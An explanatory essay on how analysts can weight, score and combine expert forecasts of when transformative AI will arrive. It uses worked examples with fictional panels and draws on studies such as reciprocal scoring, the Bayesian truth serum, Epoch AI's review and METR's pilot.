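Short AI timelines can also be tested sooner than long ones. A forecaster who is sure that AGI will come in 2027 will be wrong at the start of 2028 if it hasn't arrived by then. Only the arrival of AGI could show by 2028 that a forecaster who expects it in 2060 is wrong.

Suppose that the fictional panel starts with equal weights and 2030 passes without an arrival. A had given this outcome 20%, B 80% and C 99%. By Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that the expert gave to what happened, then rescales:

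$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i\,(1 - p_i)}{\sum_j w_j\,(1 - p_j)}.$$

The new weights are 0.2/1.99, 0.8/1.99 and 0.99/1.99, or about 10%, 40% and 50%. If AI does arrive by 2030, the weights are instead about 79%, 20% and 1%.

This rule treats early and late forecasters fairly. With equal weights, the panel gives a 33.7% chance of arrival by 2030, so A's expected weight is 0.337 × 79% + 0.663 × 10%, or a third, the same as at the start. But each year that AI doesn't arrive moves weight towards the late forecasters. Only AI's arrival can move it back, and by then a planner no longer needs the forecast.

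This is starker in the panel of D (2027 to 2031) and E (2040 to 2080). If AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2029, half of D's probability has been ruled out, and equal weights become one third for D and two thirds for E. If AI still hasn't arrived by 2031, D's weight is zero. E loses no probability before 2040 unless AI arrives by then, in which case E's weight drops to zero at once.

An analyst who uses an ordinary scoring rule gets a similar result with less justification. If 2030 passes without AI arriving, A's Brier score is 0.64 and C's is 0.0001. C would get the same score whether AI arrived in 2031 or never, so a near-perfect score doesn't show that C's forecasts for the 2030s and 2040s are any good.

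An analyst can test forecasts of distant events early by asking about intermediate steps. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI did so about 28 years sooner. This counts against respondents who thought a solution in the 2020s almost impossible, but it doesn't refute those who gave a median of 2054 with a reasonable chance of an early solution.

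When a panel answers both near-term questions and timeline questions, the two sets of results will often favour different experts. Suppose A did better than C on four related AI questions, by the same margin as the experts had over the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, and 2030 then passes without an arrival. The missed date favours C by 0.99/0.2, or about five to one. If the four questions have a correlation of 0.5, they favour A by about five to one, so the two experts end up with nearly equal weights. If the analyst treats the four questions as independent, they favour A by 65 to one, and A still has 13 times C's weight after getting the date wrong.

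## How can experts be weighted when no answer will arrive?

An analyst who can't wait for the outcome can score experts against one another or judge them by how they answer. Some of these methods began as ways of paying people to think carefully about questions that nobody can settle. A method that gets people to answer carefully may still fail at the harder task of working out whose answers are right.

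### Predicting what another group will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to reward forecasts without knowing the outcome. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks everyone to predict the other group's median. The prize falls as the squared distance between the prediction and that median grows. Forecasters who trust the other group to research the question well, and who don't expect it to err in a particular direction, maximise their expected prize by giving their own best estimate.

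The scheme could also reward laziness. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and nobody would gain by being the only one to change their answer. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and everybody expects careful work to lead to the same number, only 500 million is stable. That expectation is weak for AI timelines, because Kokotajlo and Erdil have both studied the question for years and reached very different dates.

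Suppose a forecaster cares about being right with strength α and about the prize with strength π. In the paper's model, the forecaster's best answer is then

$$f = \frac{\alpha \times \text{own estimate} + \pi \times \text{expected answer of the others}}{\alpha + \pi}.$$

Forecasters report their honest belief when they expect the others to give the same estimate. But someone who expects AGI in 2030, thinks the others will say 2050, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth should answer 2045.

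In their main test, in June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned participants to a prize for accuracy, a prize for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters, or a prize awarded by lottery.

| Group | People | Median error score (lower is better) | Median minutes spent |
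|---|---|---|---|
| Prize drawn by lot | 433 | −0.34 | 37 |
| Prize for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | 41 |
| Prize for matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | 135 |

On median forecasts, the accuracy-prize and reciprocal groups did equally well and clearly beat the lottery group. Across all five quantiles, the accuracy-prize group did slightly better than the reciprocal group, and chance probably doesn't explain the gap. The five-quantile comparison is more relevant to AI timelines, where the tails matter.

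Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 such methods in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and objects that the experiment didn't test the proposal itself. Participants were predicting the answers of proven forecasters rather than those of a group like their own. They probably took the forecasters' answers as close to the truth, which gave them an unusually strong reason to be honest. A panel of AI experts has no such reference group, because nobody has a proven record on transformative AI.

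Karger and colleagues also ran the method as they had designed it. In August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies, such as a mask mandate. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Their pooled median forecast for 2021 without any new policy was about 110,000 deaths, but the United States had recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of that September. Total deaths and the ranking of policies are separate questions, but the result shows that forecasters who excel individually and agree with each other can share a large error.

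A correct minority does badly under this kind of scoring. In 2025, according to Murphy and colleagues, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. If the organisers had scored people by squared distance from the panel's median, a forecast of 45% would have scored 0.02 and a forecast of 99% would have scored 0.15. Scored against the actual outcome, the same forecasts get 0.30 and 0.0001, so the ranking reverses.

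Private evidence creates a similar problem. A forecaster who has seen evidence the other group hasn't has an incentive to leave it out, since it can't have influenced the other group's median. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the whole team has a 0.5% chance of missing it (0.9⁵⁰). Unpublished results inside an AI company are much harder to find. If each person has a 1% chance, the team misses the fact 60% of the time.

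Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nevertheless recommended reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios, where the alternative is usually no incentive. That is a fair argument for paying forecasters this way, but not for using their scores as weights, because the scores measure how well someone knows the group's opinion.

### When a panel decides whether AGI exists

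Organisers can also let a panel settle the question itself, which forecasters call intersubjective resolution. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2026 with LEAP's AGI question, which counts AGI as having arrived once more than half the panelists agree that it has. This avoids a dispute with one referee over whether a system really outperforms professionals in every desk job, but the experts have to forecast their colleagues as well as AI:

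$$P(\text{panel says yes}) = P(\text{AGI})\,P(\text{yes} \mid \text{AGI}) + P(\text{no AGI})\,P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no AGI}).$$

Suppose an expert thinks the panel would recognise AGI 90% of the time if it had arrived and wrongly announce it 5% of the time if it had not. If this expert gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050, the right answer to LEAP's question is 39%, almost the same. If the expert gives AGI a 5% chance by 2030, the right answer is 9%, nearly double. Early dates are therefore the most sensitive to doubts about the panel. The panel may also be slow, so an expert who expects AGI in 2035 but expects most colleagues to recognise it in 2040 should answer 2040.

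The institute has planned LEAP's surveys only through 2028, but the median expert's date is 2050. A successor panel, with members nobody has chosen yet, would have to hold the vote.

An earlier LEAP question caused a more serious problem. In the summer of 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. In November, Murphy and colleagues reported the 23% as the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

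A reader of the institute's online announcement objected that the experts had predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. A second reader raised this with the report's authors, who changed the wording. In the corrected text, 23% is the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

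The two numbers can differ a lot. An expert might think rapid progress 23% likely, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% otherwise. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%, and the most likely share is 20%. The expert could therefore answer 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on how they read the question. The institute's squared-error scoring rule favours 36%, but few people would work that out in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question, so correcting the report couldn't reveal what the other respondents had meant.

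The organisers defended the design by saying they wanted questions they could score, since people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. They also pointed out that a stubborn panelist who will call any outcome "rapid" can still usefully predict what everyone else will say. Both arguments are reasonable, but they support asking experts to predict others' answers as well as give their own view. The 2026 AGI question is better in one respect because it asks for a probability.

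### Answers more popular than people expect

Dražen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, designed a method in 2004 that can favour a minority. In the Bayesian truth serum, each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Write $x_k$ for the share who choose answer *k*, $\bar{y}_k$ for the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and $y_k$ for one person's own prediction. In its simplest version, a person who chooses answer *k* scores

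$$\ln\frac{x_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{x_j}.$$

The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The sum rewards accurate predictions of the others' answers and is at most zero.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same comparison to pick an answer for the whole group. Suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Sixty-five say yes and 35 say no, but on average they predicted that 85 would say yes and 15 no. "No" has more than twice its predicted support, so the rule chooses it, which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. PsyPost (2017) explains that in real surveys almost everyone expected others to answer yes, but noticeably fewer did. People who know about Harrisburg also know the common mistake and allow for it in their predictions, while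 people who make the mistake don't suspect that there is another answer.

MIT reported that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote on questions such as state capitals, dermatologists' diagnoses and auction prices for art, and 22% to 24% fewer than votes that took people's confidence into account. Some people in the crowd could know the answers to those questions, but nobody can know the answer to a forecast in advance, and the rule did less well in a test on American football games. According to Lehmann, even forecasts from people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable were slightly worse than those of media experts. The researchers had first reported the opposite and then published a correction.

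For AI timelines, the rule's result would depend on small errors in experts' predictions of each other's answers. Suppose that 40 of 100 experts say AGI will arrive by 2040 and 60 say it won't. Each camp overestimates its own size, so the early camp predicts that 60% will say yes and the late camp predicts 25%. The average prediction is 39%, so "yes" wins by one point. If the late camp had predicted 30%, the average would be 42% and "no" would win. If the experts look up the latest LEAP results, everyone predicts the true split, and neither answer is surprisingly popular.

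The theory also assumes that people start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen, but experts who disagree about whether AI research can speed itself up start from different beliefs. People can also agree on false answers that pay at least as well as honest ones. In an experiment Lehmann describes, participants in a simpler game of this kind soon learned to do this, while people paid a flat fee reported more honestly.

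Most experiments on the truth serum have not tested its scoring, because the researchers told participants that honesty would earn them the most without explaining the formula. This often works. In one study, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when no money changed hands, people who had to pay gave 44%, and people who were told that honesty would earn them the most said 47%. Such a statement might help with AI experts who feel pressure to repeat a public position, but not with experts who sincerely believe something false.

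Another method, choice-matching, pairs the distant question with one that will resolve soon. Each expert might be asked whether AGI will arrive by 2040 and what next year's best benchmark score will be. The expert's reward depends partly on how accurately everyone who gave the same AGI answer predicts the benchmark score. Experts then have a reason to answer the AGI question honestly, provided they believe that those who share their view will also make the best near-term forecasts. A study in Warsaw that paired solar panels with reforestation found that only 54% of people thought support for one went with support for the other, and 25% thought the opposite. The link is weak for AI too, since Lifland and Erdil could agree on next year's benchmarks while their timelines differ by decades.

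### Reasons, revisions and narrow ranges

Analysts can weight experts by how they answer. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 ways of combining probabilities, many of which do this. Some gave more weight to people who offered more distinct reasons, wrote longer comments or changed their estimates more after discussion. Others favoured people who gave narrow ranges, or precise figures such as 63% rather than a round 65%.

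The team used three sets of questions with known answers. For the first, participants at a 2019 workshop judged whether 25 findings from social and behavioural science held up when other researchers repeated the studies. The other two came from the US intelligence agencies' forecasting tournament. One contained forecasts from groups that used the IDEA discussion protocol, and the other drew on 4,844 forecasters from the winning team.

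The methods hardly differed in accuracy. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.15 on the workshop questions, from 0.09 to 0.10 for the IDEA groups and from 0.06 to 0.08 for the winning team's forecasters. The plain average and the median ranked near the bottom on several measures, but the margins were too small to mean much. Hanea and colleagues could not say whether behavioural weights justified collecting the extra information.

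The best-performing method averaged the experts' probabilities without using their behaviour, then pushed the average towards 0% or 100% by an amount the team had tuned using the known answers. With the setting used for the workshop data, it would turn 33.7%, the linear pool of the fictional experts A, B and C, into 11%. This adjustment helps when the average is usually on the right side of 50%, as it was on more than 84% of these questions. It would have worsened the forecasts for the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, where superforecasters and experts had both thought a gold medal for AI very unlikely.

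Individual weights also carry risks. Methods that used the width of people's ranges did fairly well in this study, taking four of the top five places by Brier score on the workshop questions. But weighting the August 2026 forecasts of Automated Coder in inverse proportion to the years between the 10% and 90% dates would give Kokotajlo 82% of the weight, Halstead 12% and Lifland 6%, because their ranges are a little over three years, 23 years and 43 years. Hanea and colleagues note that confidence is a useful guide only where people's knowledge is right more often than it is misleading.

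Weighting by revisions was the best method on one measure for the workshop data and among the worst on the others. A large revision may mean that an expert learned something or merely gave in to the group, and an expert who was right from the start has no reason to revise. Weighting by reasons did poorly on the workshop questions by Brier score, perhaps because participants talked in person and didn't write everything down. LEAP would allow a better test, since Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of written explanations from its first three waves. But more reasons needn't mean better ones, and the late forecasters in the 2022 tournament could list as many as the early ones.

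Credentials don't look like a better basis for weights, since reputation did not predict performance in the six panels that Colson and Cooke cite. The workshop team found a weak but real link between accuracy and scores on an optional quiz about statistics and research methods. This result favours testing what people know over counting their publications. The choice would change little for AI timelines, because LEAP's professional groups made similar forecasts.

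### Letting judges set the weights

An analyst can also ask informed people how much they trust each forecast. Epoch AI did this in a review of published AI timelines from around 2022. Eight of its staff divided their trust among five models and, separately, among five judgement-based forecasts. For each model, they considered how likely its assumptions were to be essentially accurate.

| Model | Chance of transformative AI by 2050 | Lowest weight | Highest weight | Average weight |
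|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's comparison with the computing needs of brains and evolution | 47% | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Base rates for research goals not yet achieved | 11% | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Past changes in the growth of the economy | 8% | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Count of the insights still needed | 8% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Simulation of a whole human brain | 25% | 0 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Epoch AI combined the models in a linear pool using the average weights and got a 27% chance by 2050 and a median of 2089. Using only the weights of the judge who most trusted Cotra's model would give about 41% by 2050, while using those of the judge who trusted it least would give 16%. Epoch AI warned that the combined dates were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the method of combining the models.

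The judges also disagreed about how to weight the five judgement-based forecasts, but this mattered much less. Those forecasts put the chance by 2050 between 40% and 63%, and a linear pool using any one judge's weights would give between 54% and 59%. Epoch AI used a weighted geometric mean of odds and got 57%, with a median of 2045. Weights matter most when the forecasts are far apart, but that is also when the judges have the least evidence for choosing them.

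Judges tend to trust forecasts that share their own assumptions. Those who gave more weight to Cotra's model also tended to give more to Cotra's personal forecast, which is a separate entry in the review. Among the judgement-based forecasts, the staff gave the highest average weight, 0.40, to Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters whose work most of the staff knew. They gave only 0.08 to a survey of 738 AI researchers. These weights may well be sensible, but another organisation's staff could reasonably have reversed them.

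Epoch AI also had to decide which forecasts the judges would see. It included only those with enough explanation and an easily summarised probability distribution. It named Kokotajlo's as one it had left out, so his timeline had a weight of zero in the review without any judge considering it. Kokotajlo later helped to write *AI 2027*, which has anticipated the pace of AI progress better than most forecasts.

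## Should forecasts this far apart be combined at all?

Epoch AI's judges could move the combined chance of transformative AI by 2050 from 16% to 41% by weighting the models differently. An analyst with no good reason to prefer one set of weights can instead show decision-makers each forecast separately. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has long interviewed climate experts, generally recommends this, especially when experts disagree about how a system works.

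### Sixteen climate scientists, one row each

In 1995 Morgan and David Keith published the results of long interviews with 16 climate scientists, who were asked, among other things, how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty* (Morgan, 2003) reprints the chart of their answers, with one row per expert. In each row, a line runs from the lowest to the highest value the expert thought possible, a box covers the middle half of the probability, and dots mark the mean and median.

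Most of the rows overlap. The exception is one scientist who expected only about 0.3 °C of warming and gave a narrow range. An equal-weight pool would have given this view 1/16 of the weight, or about 6%, producing a small bump near zero on the pooled curve. The outlier was almost certainly wrong, because the world has already warmed by more than 1 °C since pre-industrial times while carbon dioxide has risen by only about half, but that was harder to know in 1995.

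In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan objects to pooling mainly because, when experts use very different models of the science, the combined distribution may not represent anybody's judgement. For example, a linear pool of forecasts from the fictional experts D (2027 to 2031) and E (2040 to 2080) puts half the probability on each period, though each expert is certain that the other's period is wrong.

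A 2009 report that Morgan led for the US government's Climate Change Science Program (CCSP) adds that the outlier on a panel may be right and everyone else wrong. Analysts choose a panel to cover every school of thought, so the number of experts in each school doesn't show how likely that school is to be right. Keith's *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996) makes the same point. If the analyst invites two people who think like D and one who thinks like E, D's view gets two thirds of the weight instead of half, without any new evidence about AI.

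CCSP advises that when the experts' distributions barely overlap, it is often best to run the whole analysis once for each school of thought. Decision-makers can then see whether the disagreement changes the decision.

Morgan's team did something similar with a computer model of climate policy. The probability that a particular carbon tax would do more good than harm ranged from 0.15 to 0.95, depending on the model's assumptions. So they stopped looking for the best policy and sought one that did well across many versions of the model. A policy adjusted according to the concentration of greenhouse gases, rather than emissions or temperature, seemed to do best.

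Listing the forecasts separately is no better than averaging them if none of the experts can predict when transformative AI will arrive. Morgan warns that the further a question moves from natural science towards human behaviour, the more one should ask whether anyone has predictive expertise. The warning applies here because the arrival date depends on investment and regulation as well as engineering.

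### The planner who needs one number

An official who has to approve or reject a budget can't act on 16 rows of forecasts. An early paper on the subject, *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, starts with a decision-maker who knows little about a quantity, consults several experts, and must somehow merge their distributions before using them in a formal analysis.

A planner who refuses to merge them still has to act, and the action implies weights. Suppose a safeguard costs 20 and prevents a loss of 100 if AI arrives by 2030, so it is worth buying when the chance of arrival is above 20%. The planner has heard from two fictional experts, A, who says 80%, and C, who says 1%. With weight *w* on A, the planner should buy if

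$$0.8w + 0.01(1-w) > 0.2,$$

which means *w* above 24%. A planner who buys has in effect given A at least that much weight, but hasn't written it down where anyone could challenge it.

A linear pool can be reasonable even if no expert believes the result, provided that each weight is the planner's probability that the expert is right. The pool then follows from the ordinary rules of probability and describes the planner's beliefs, not any expert's. For example, a patient whose two doctors are each sure of a different diagnosis can reasonably give each diagnosis a 50% probability. Cooke and Goossens similarly write that no member of a panel has to adopt the combined distribution as a personal belief.

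This reading also explains why the pool can make two events dependent when every expert thinks they are independent. Suppose A gives AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 and a war over chip factories a 10% chance, while B gives 20% and 50%, and both think the two events are independent. The pool gives AI 50%, the war 30%, and both together (8% + 10%)/2, or 9%. If the events were independent in the pool, the last figure would be 15%. The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner proved in 1983 that pools of this kind can't in general preserve independence, and critics count this against such pools. But the dependence makes sense for a planner who is unsure whether to believe A or B, because a war would be evidence for B, who expects AI later.

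Treating each expert's weight as the probability that the expert is right assumes that exactly one of them is, which few planners believe about AI. A planner can add an option for "none of them" but then has to supply a forecast for it. Equal weights would also mean that each expert is equally likely to be right, which the analyst's choice of panel can't justify.

In a 2007 paper, Cooke distinguishes three reasons for consulting experts: to take a census of their views, to reach a political compromise, or to reach what he calls rational consensus, where the group agrees on a method in advance and accepts its result for the purpose at hand. Morgan's chart is a good census, but the planner with a budget to approve needs something closer to rational consensus.

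### When does one expert deserve more weight?

Philosophers have argued both that colleagues should defer to each other and that nobody should get extra weight without proof. In 1981 Lehrer and Wagner argued that an expert who refuses to average with colleagues is dogmatic, because refusing amounts to giving them a weight of zero. In their model, which Martini and Sprenger (2015) review in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, each expert divides a total weight of 1 among everyone on the panel, replaces their own estimate with the weighted average, and repeats.

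If A, at 80%, gives B a weight of 0.2, and B, at 20%, gives A a weight of 0.4, their forecasts move to 68% and 44% after one round and eventually converge on 60%. If A had given B a weight of only 0.05, they would have converged on 73%. The model therefore gives stubborn experts more influence. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan concluded that it describes social influence better than it describes the search for truth.

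Dominik Klein and Jan Sprenger asked when unequal weights reduce error. They treated each expert's estimate as the truth plus an independent random error, which makes the best weights inversely proportional to the variances of the errors. For three experts with variances of 1, 2 and 4, the best weights are 57%, 29% and 14%. The combined estimate then has a variance of 0.57, compared with 0.78 for equal weights.

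Nobody knows the variances that precisely, but Klein and Sprenger proved that any weights between the equal ones and the best ones beat the plain average. For example, weights of 50%, 32% and 18% give 0.58. So an analyst who moves cautiously from equal weights toward the best ones gains most of the benefit.

For AI timelines, it is hard to know which experts should get more weight. Martini and Sprenger imagine an economist and a political scientist who forecast China's growth over the next 50 years. The economist has an excellent record on economic indicators and the political scientist on geopolitics. Which record matters more depends on whether economics or politics will drive China's growth, and that is part of what they disagree about. The same problem arises with a specialist in AI benchmarks and a specialist in how slowly companies adopt new technology. Martini and Sprenger put the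 burden of proof on whoever wants unequal weights.

### When the average is enough and when it isn't

The safeguard example shows how much the decision matters to whether the forecasts should be combined. In the full fictional panel, A, B and C put arrival by 2030 at 80%, 20% and 1%, and their forecasts get equal weight. The planner can buy the safeguard now for 20, or wait a year and pay 30.

| Choice | If A is right | If B is right | If C is right | Average |
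|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 60 | 0 | −19 | 13.7 |
| Buy in a year regardless | 50 | −10 | −29 | 3.7 |
| Wait, and buy only if A proves right | 50 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |

If the only options are to buy now or never, the combined figure is enough to decide. The pool's 33.7% gives an expected gain of 33.7 − 20, or 13.7, which equals the average in the table. A panel whose three members all said 33.7% would lead to the same decision.

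If the planner can wait, the two panels lead to opposite decisions. When every expert says 33.7%, waiting can't reveal who is right, so the planner should buy now. When the panel is split, waiting is worth 16.7 if the planner learns during the year whose view is correct and AI doesn't arrive in the meantime. If the chance of learning this is *r*, waiting is worth 16.7*r* + 3.7(1 − *r*), which beats buying now only if *r* is above about 77%.

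The spread also matters for projects that are useful only if timelines are short or only if they are long. Suppose a funder with a budget of 100 believes D and E equally, and that money spent on the right kind of project produces value equal to its square root. Spending everything on quick projects, which suit D's forecast, or on slow ones, which suit E's, produces 10 if that forecast is right and nothing if it is wrong, an average of 5. An even split produces 7.1 whether D or E is right. A funder who saw only the pool's mean date of 2044 would have spent everything on slow projects.

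Disagreement can also raise the expected harm. Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) showed that if damage from warming rises ever more steeply, greater uncertainty always means greater expected damage, and extended the argument to disagreement among experts. Suppose a government will be ready for transformative AI in 2050, and the harm from an earlier arrival is the square of the number of years it falls short. One expert forecasts 2030 and another 2060. The average harm is (400 + 0)/2, or 200, whereas the harm at the average date, 2045, is only 25.

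Morgan says that analysts should definitely not feed a combined distribution into a non-linear model such as this one. That advice is too strict for a linear pool of one quantity, because the pool's expected harm equals the weighted average of the experts' expected harms, however curved the harm function is. It is right when experts differ on several inputs at once. Suppose expert A gives arrival a probability of 80% and a severity of 10, while expert B gives 20% and 2. Their expected harms are 8 and 0.4, which average 4.2, but averaging the inputs first gives 50% × 6, or 3. The analyst should run each expert's complete view through the model and combine only the results.

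### Splitting the forecast into parts

An analyst can also ask each expert for dates under several scenarios that differ on the disputed assumptions, such as one with a government limit on large training runs and one without. The planner would then supply the scenarios' probabilities. The scenarios have to cover every possibility without overlapping. They should also be short, because extra detail makes a scenario more vivid but cannot make it more probable.

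Breaking the question into steps is more informative. Suppose two experts, K and L, estimate the chance that AI will transform the economy by 2040 through automated AI research.

| Step | K | L |
|---|---|---|
| Companies automate AI research | 90% | 70% |
| That sets off a rapid feedback loop | 80% | 20% |
| The loop transforms the economy by 2040 | 90% | 80% |
| All three | 65% | 11% |

If L adopted K's figure for the feedback loop, L's total would rise from 11% to 45%. Adopting K's figure for either of the other steps would raise it to no more than 14%. Nearly all their disagreement is about the loop, so further research should focus there. The table covers only one route, and a complete forecast would add the chance that AI transforms the economy some other way.

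Risk analysts have asked experts to judge how likely competing scientific theories are to be correct. Morgan describes work by John Evans and colleagues on the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde, in which experts did this for several models of the body's response.

A third approach is to search for questions whose answers would change forecasters' minds. A forecaster's present probability is an average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose A gives an 80% chance of arrival by 2030 and B gives 20%. They consider whether AI will complete a month-long research project by the end of 2027. A thinks this 70% likely, and would move to 95% if it happened and 45% if it didn't. B thinks it 20% likely, and would move to 60% or 10%. Either answer would shrink the gap between them from 60 points to 35.

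A benchmark that both forecasters expect AI to beat would be much less useful. If both put the chance at 90%, the likely result is that AI beats it, which would move A to 82% and B to 21% and leave them 61 points apart. If AI failed, A would move to 62% and B to 11%.

### The METR pilot

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting to estimate the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. A threefold acceleration meant that some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

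The organisers measured progress in effective compute. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

The median expert gave the acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When the participants repeated the forecast assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. Both groups thought that AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would reveal little, since many of them expected it by 2027 anyway.

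METR concludes that the month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration, but that holds only if AI succeeds at them. The experts' forecast barely moved when they assumed success, so it would also barely move after a failure, unless they were nearly certain of success. A superforecaster who goes from 8% to 18% on success must fall below 8% on failure, which would widen the gap. This argument is rough because the figures are medians from a handful of people.

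The same participants disagreed far more about consequences. The organisers asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy consumption within a year. The median expert gave each event a probability above 18%, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, so the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, and doubted that AGI would change energy use so fast, citing physical limits and human intervention.

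So the two groups could come to agree on when AI research will speed up and still be decades apart on when transformative AI will arrive, which people define by its effect on society. METR calls the results only suggestive and notes that participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

### Looking for the roots of disagreement about AI risk

An earlier study looked for such questions more thoroughly, but about the danger of AI rather than when it will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament, and Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published it as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The 22 participants, some worried about AI and some sceptical, spent many hours reading and discussing the other side's arguments.

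The two groups barely converged. At the end of the study, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Ethical Psychology, a site that reposted a journalist's account of the study, reasonably concludes that the disagreement doesn't come from missing information or unfamiliar arguments, since so much exposure to information and arguments would otherwise have moved people further.

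The participants also proposed questions that would resolve by 2030 and estimated how likely the catastrophe would be given each possible answer. The researchers then calculated how much the answer to each question should be expected to change people's minds. One of the best questions was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 points by only about one point.

The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or another severe harm to humanity in that time, and the worried group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours, in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), described this as one of the study's most thought-provoking results. Much of the disagreement about the risk by 2100 may therefore be about timing, or about how quickly people could respond.

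The organisers chose participants for their opposing views, so the size of the gap isn't evidence about experts in general, and people may change their minds more readily about dates than about catastrophes. Even so, the planner in the safeguard example should wait only if there is at least a 77% chance of learning within a year which expert is right. The chance is far lower in a dispute where answering one of the best available questions would close a twentieth of the gap by 2030.
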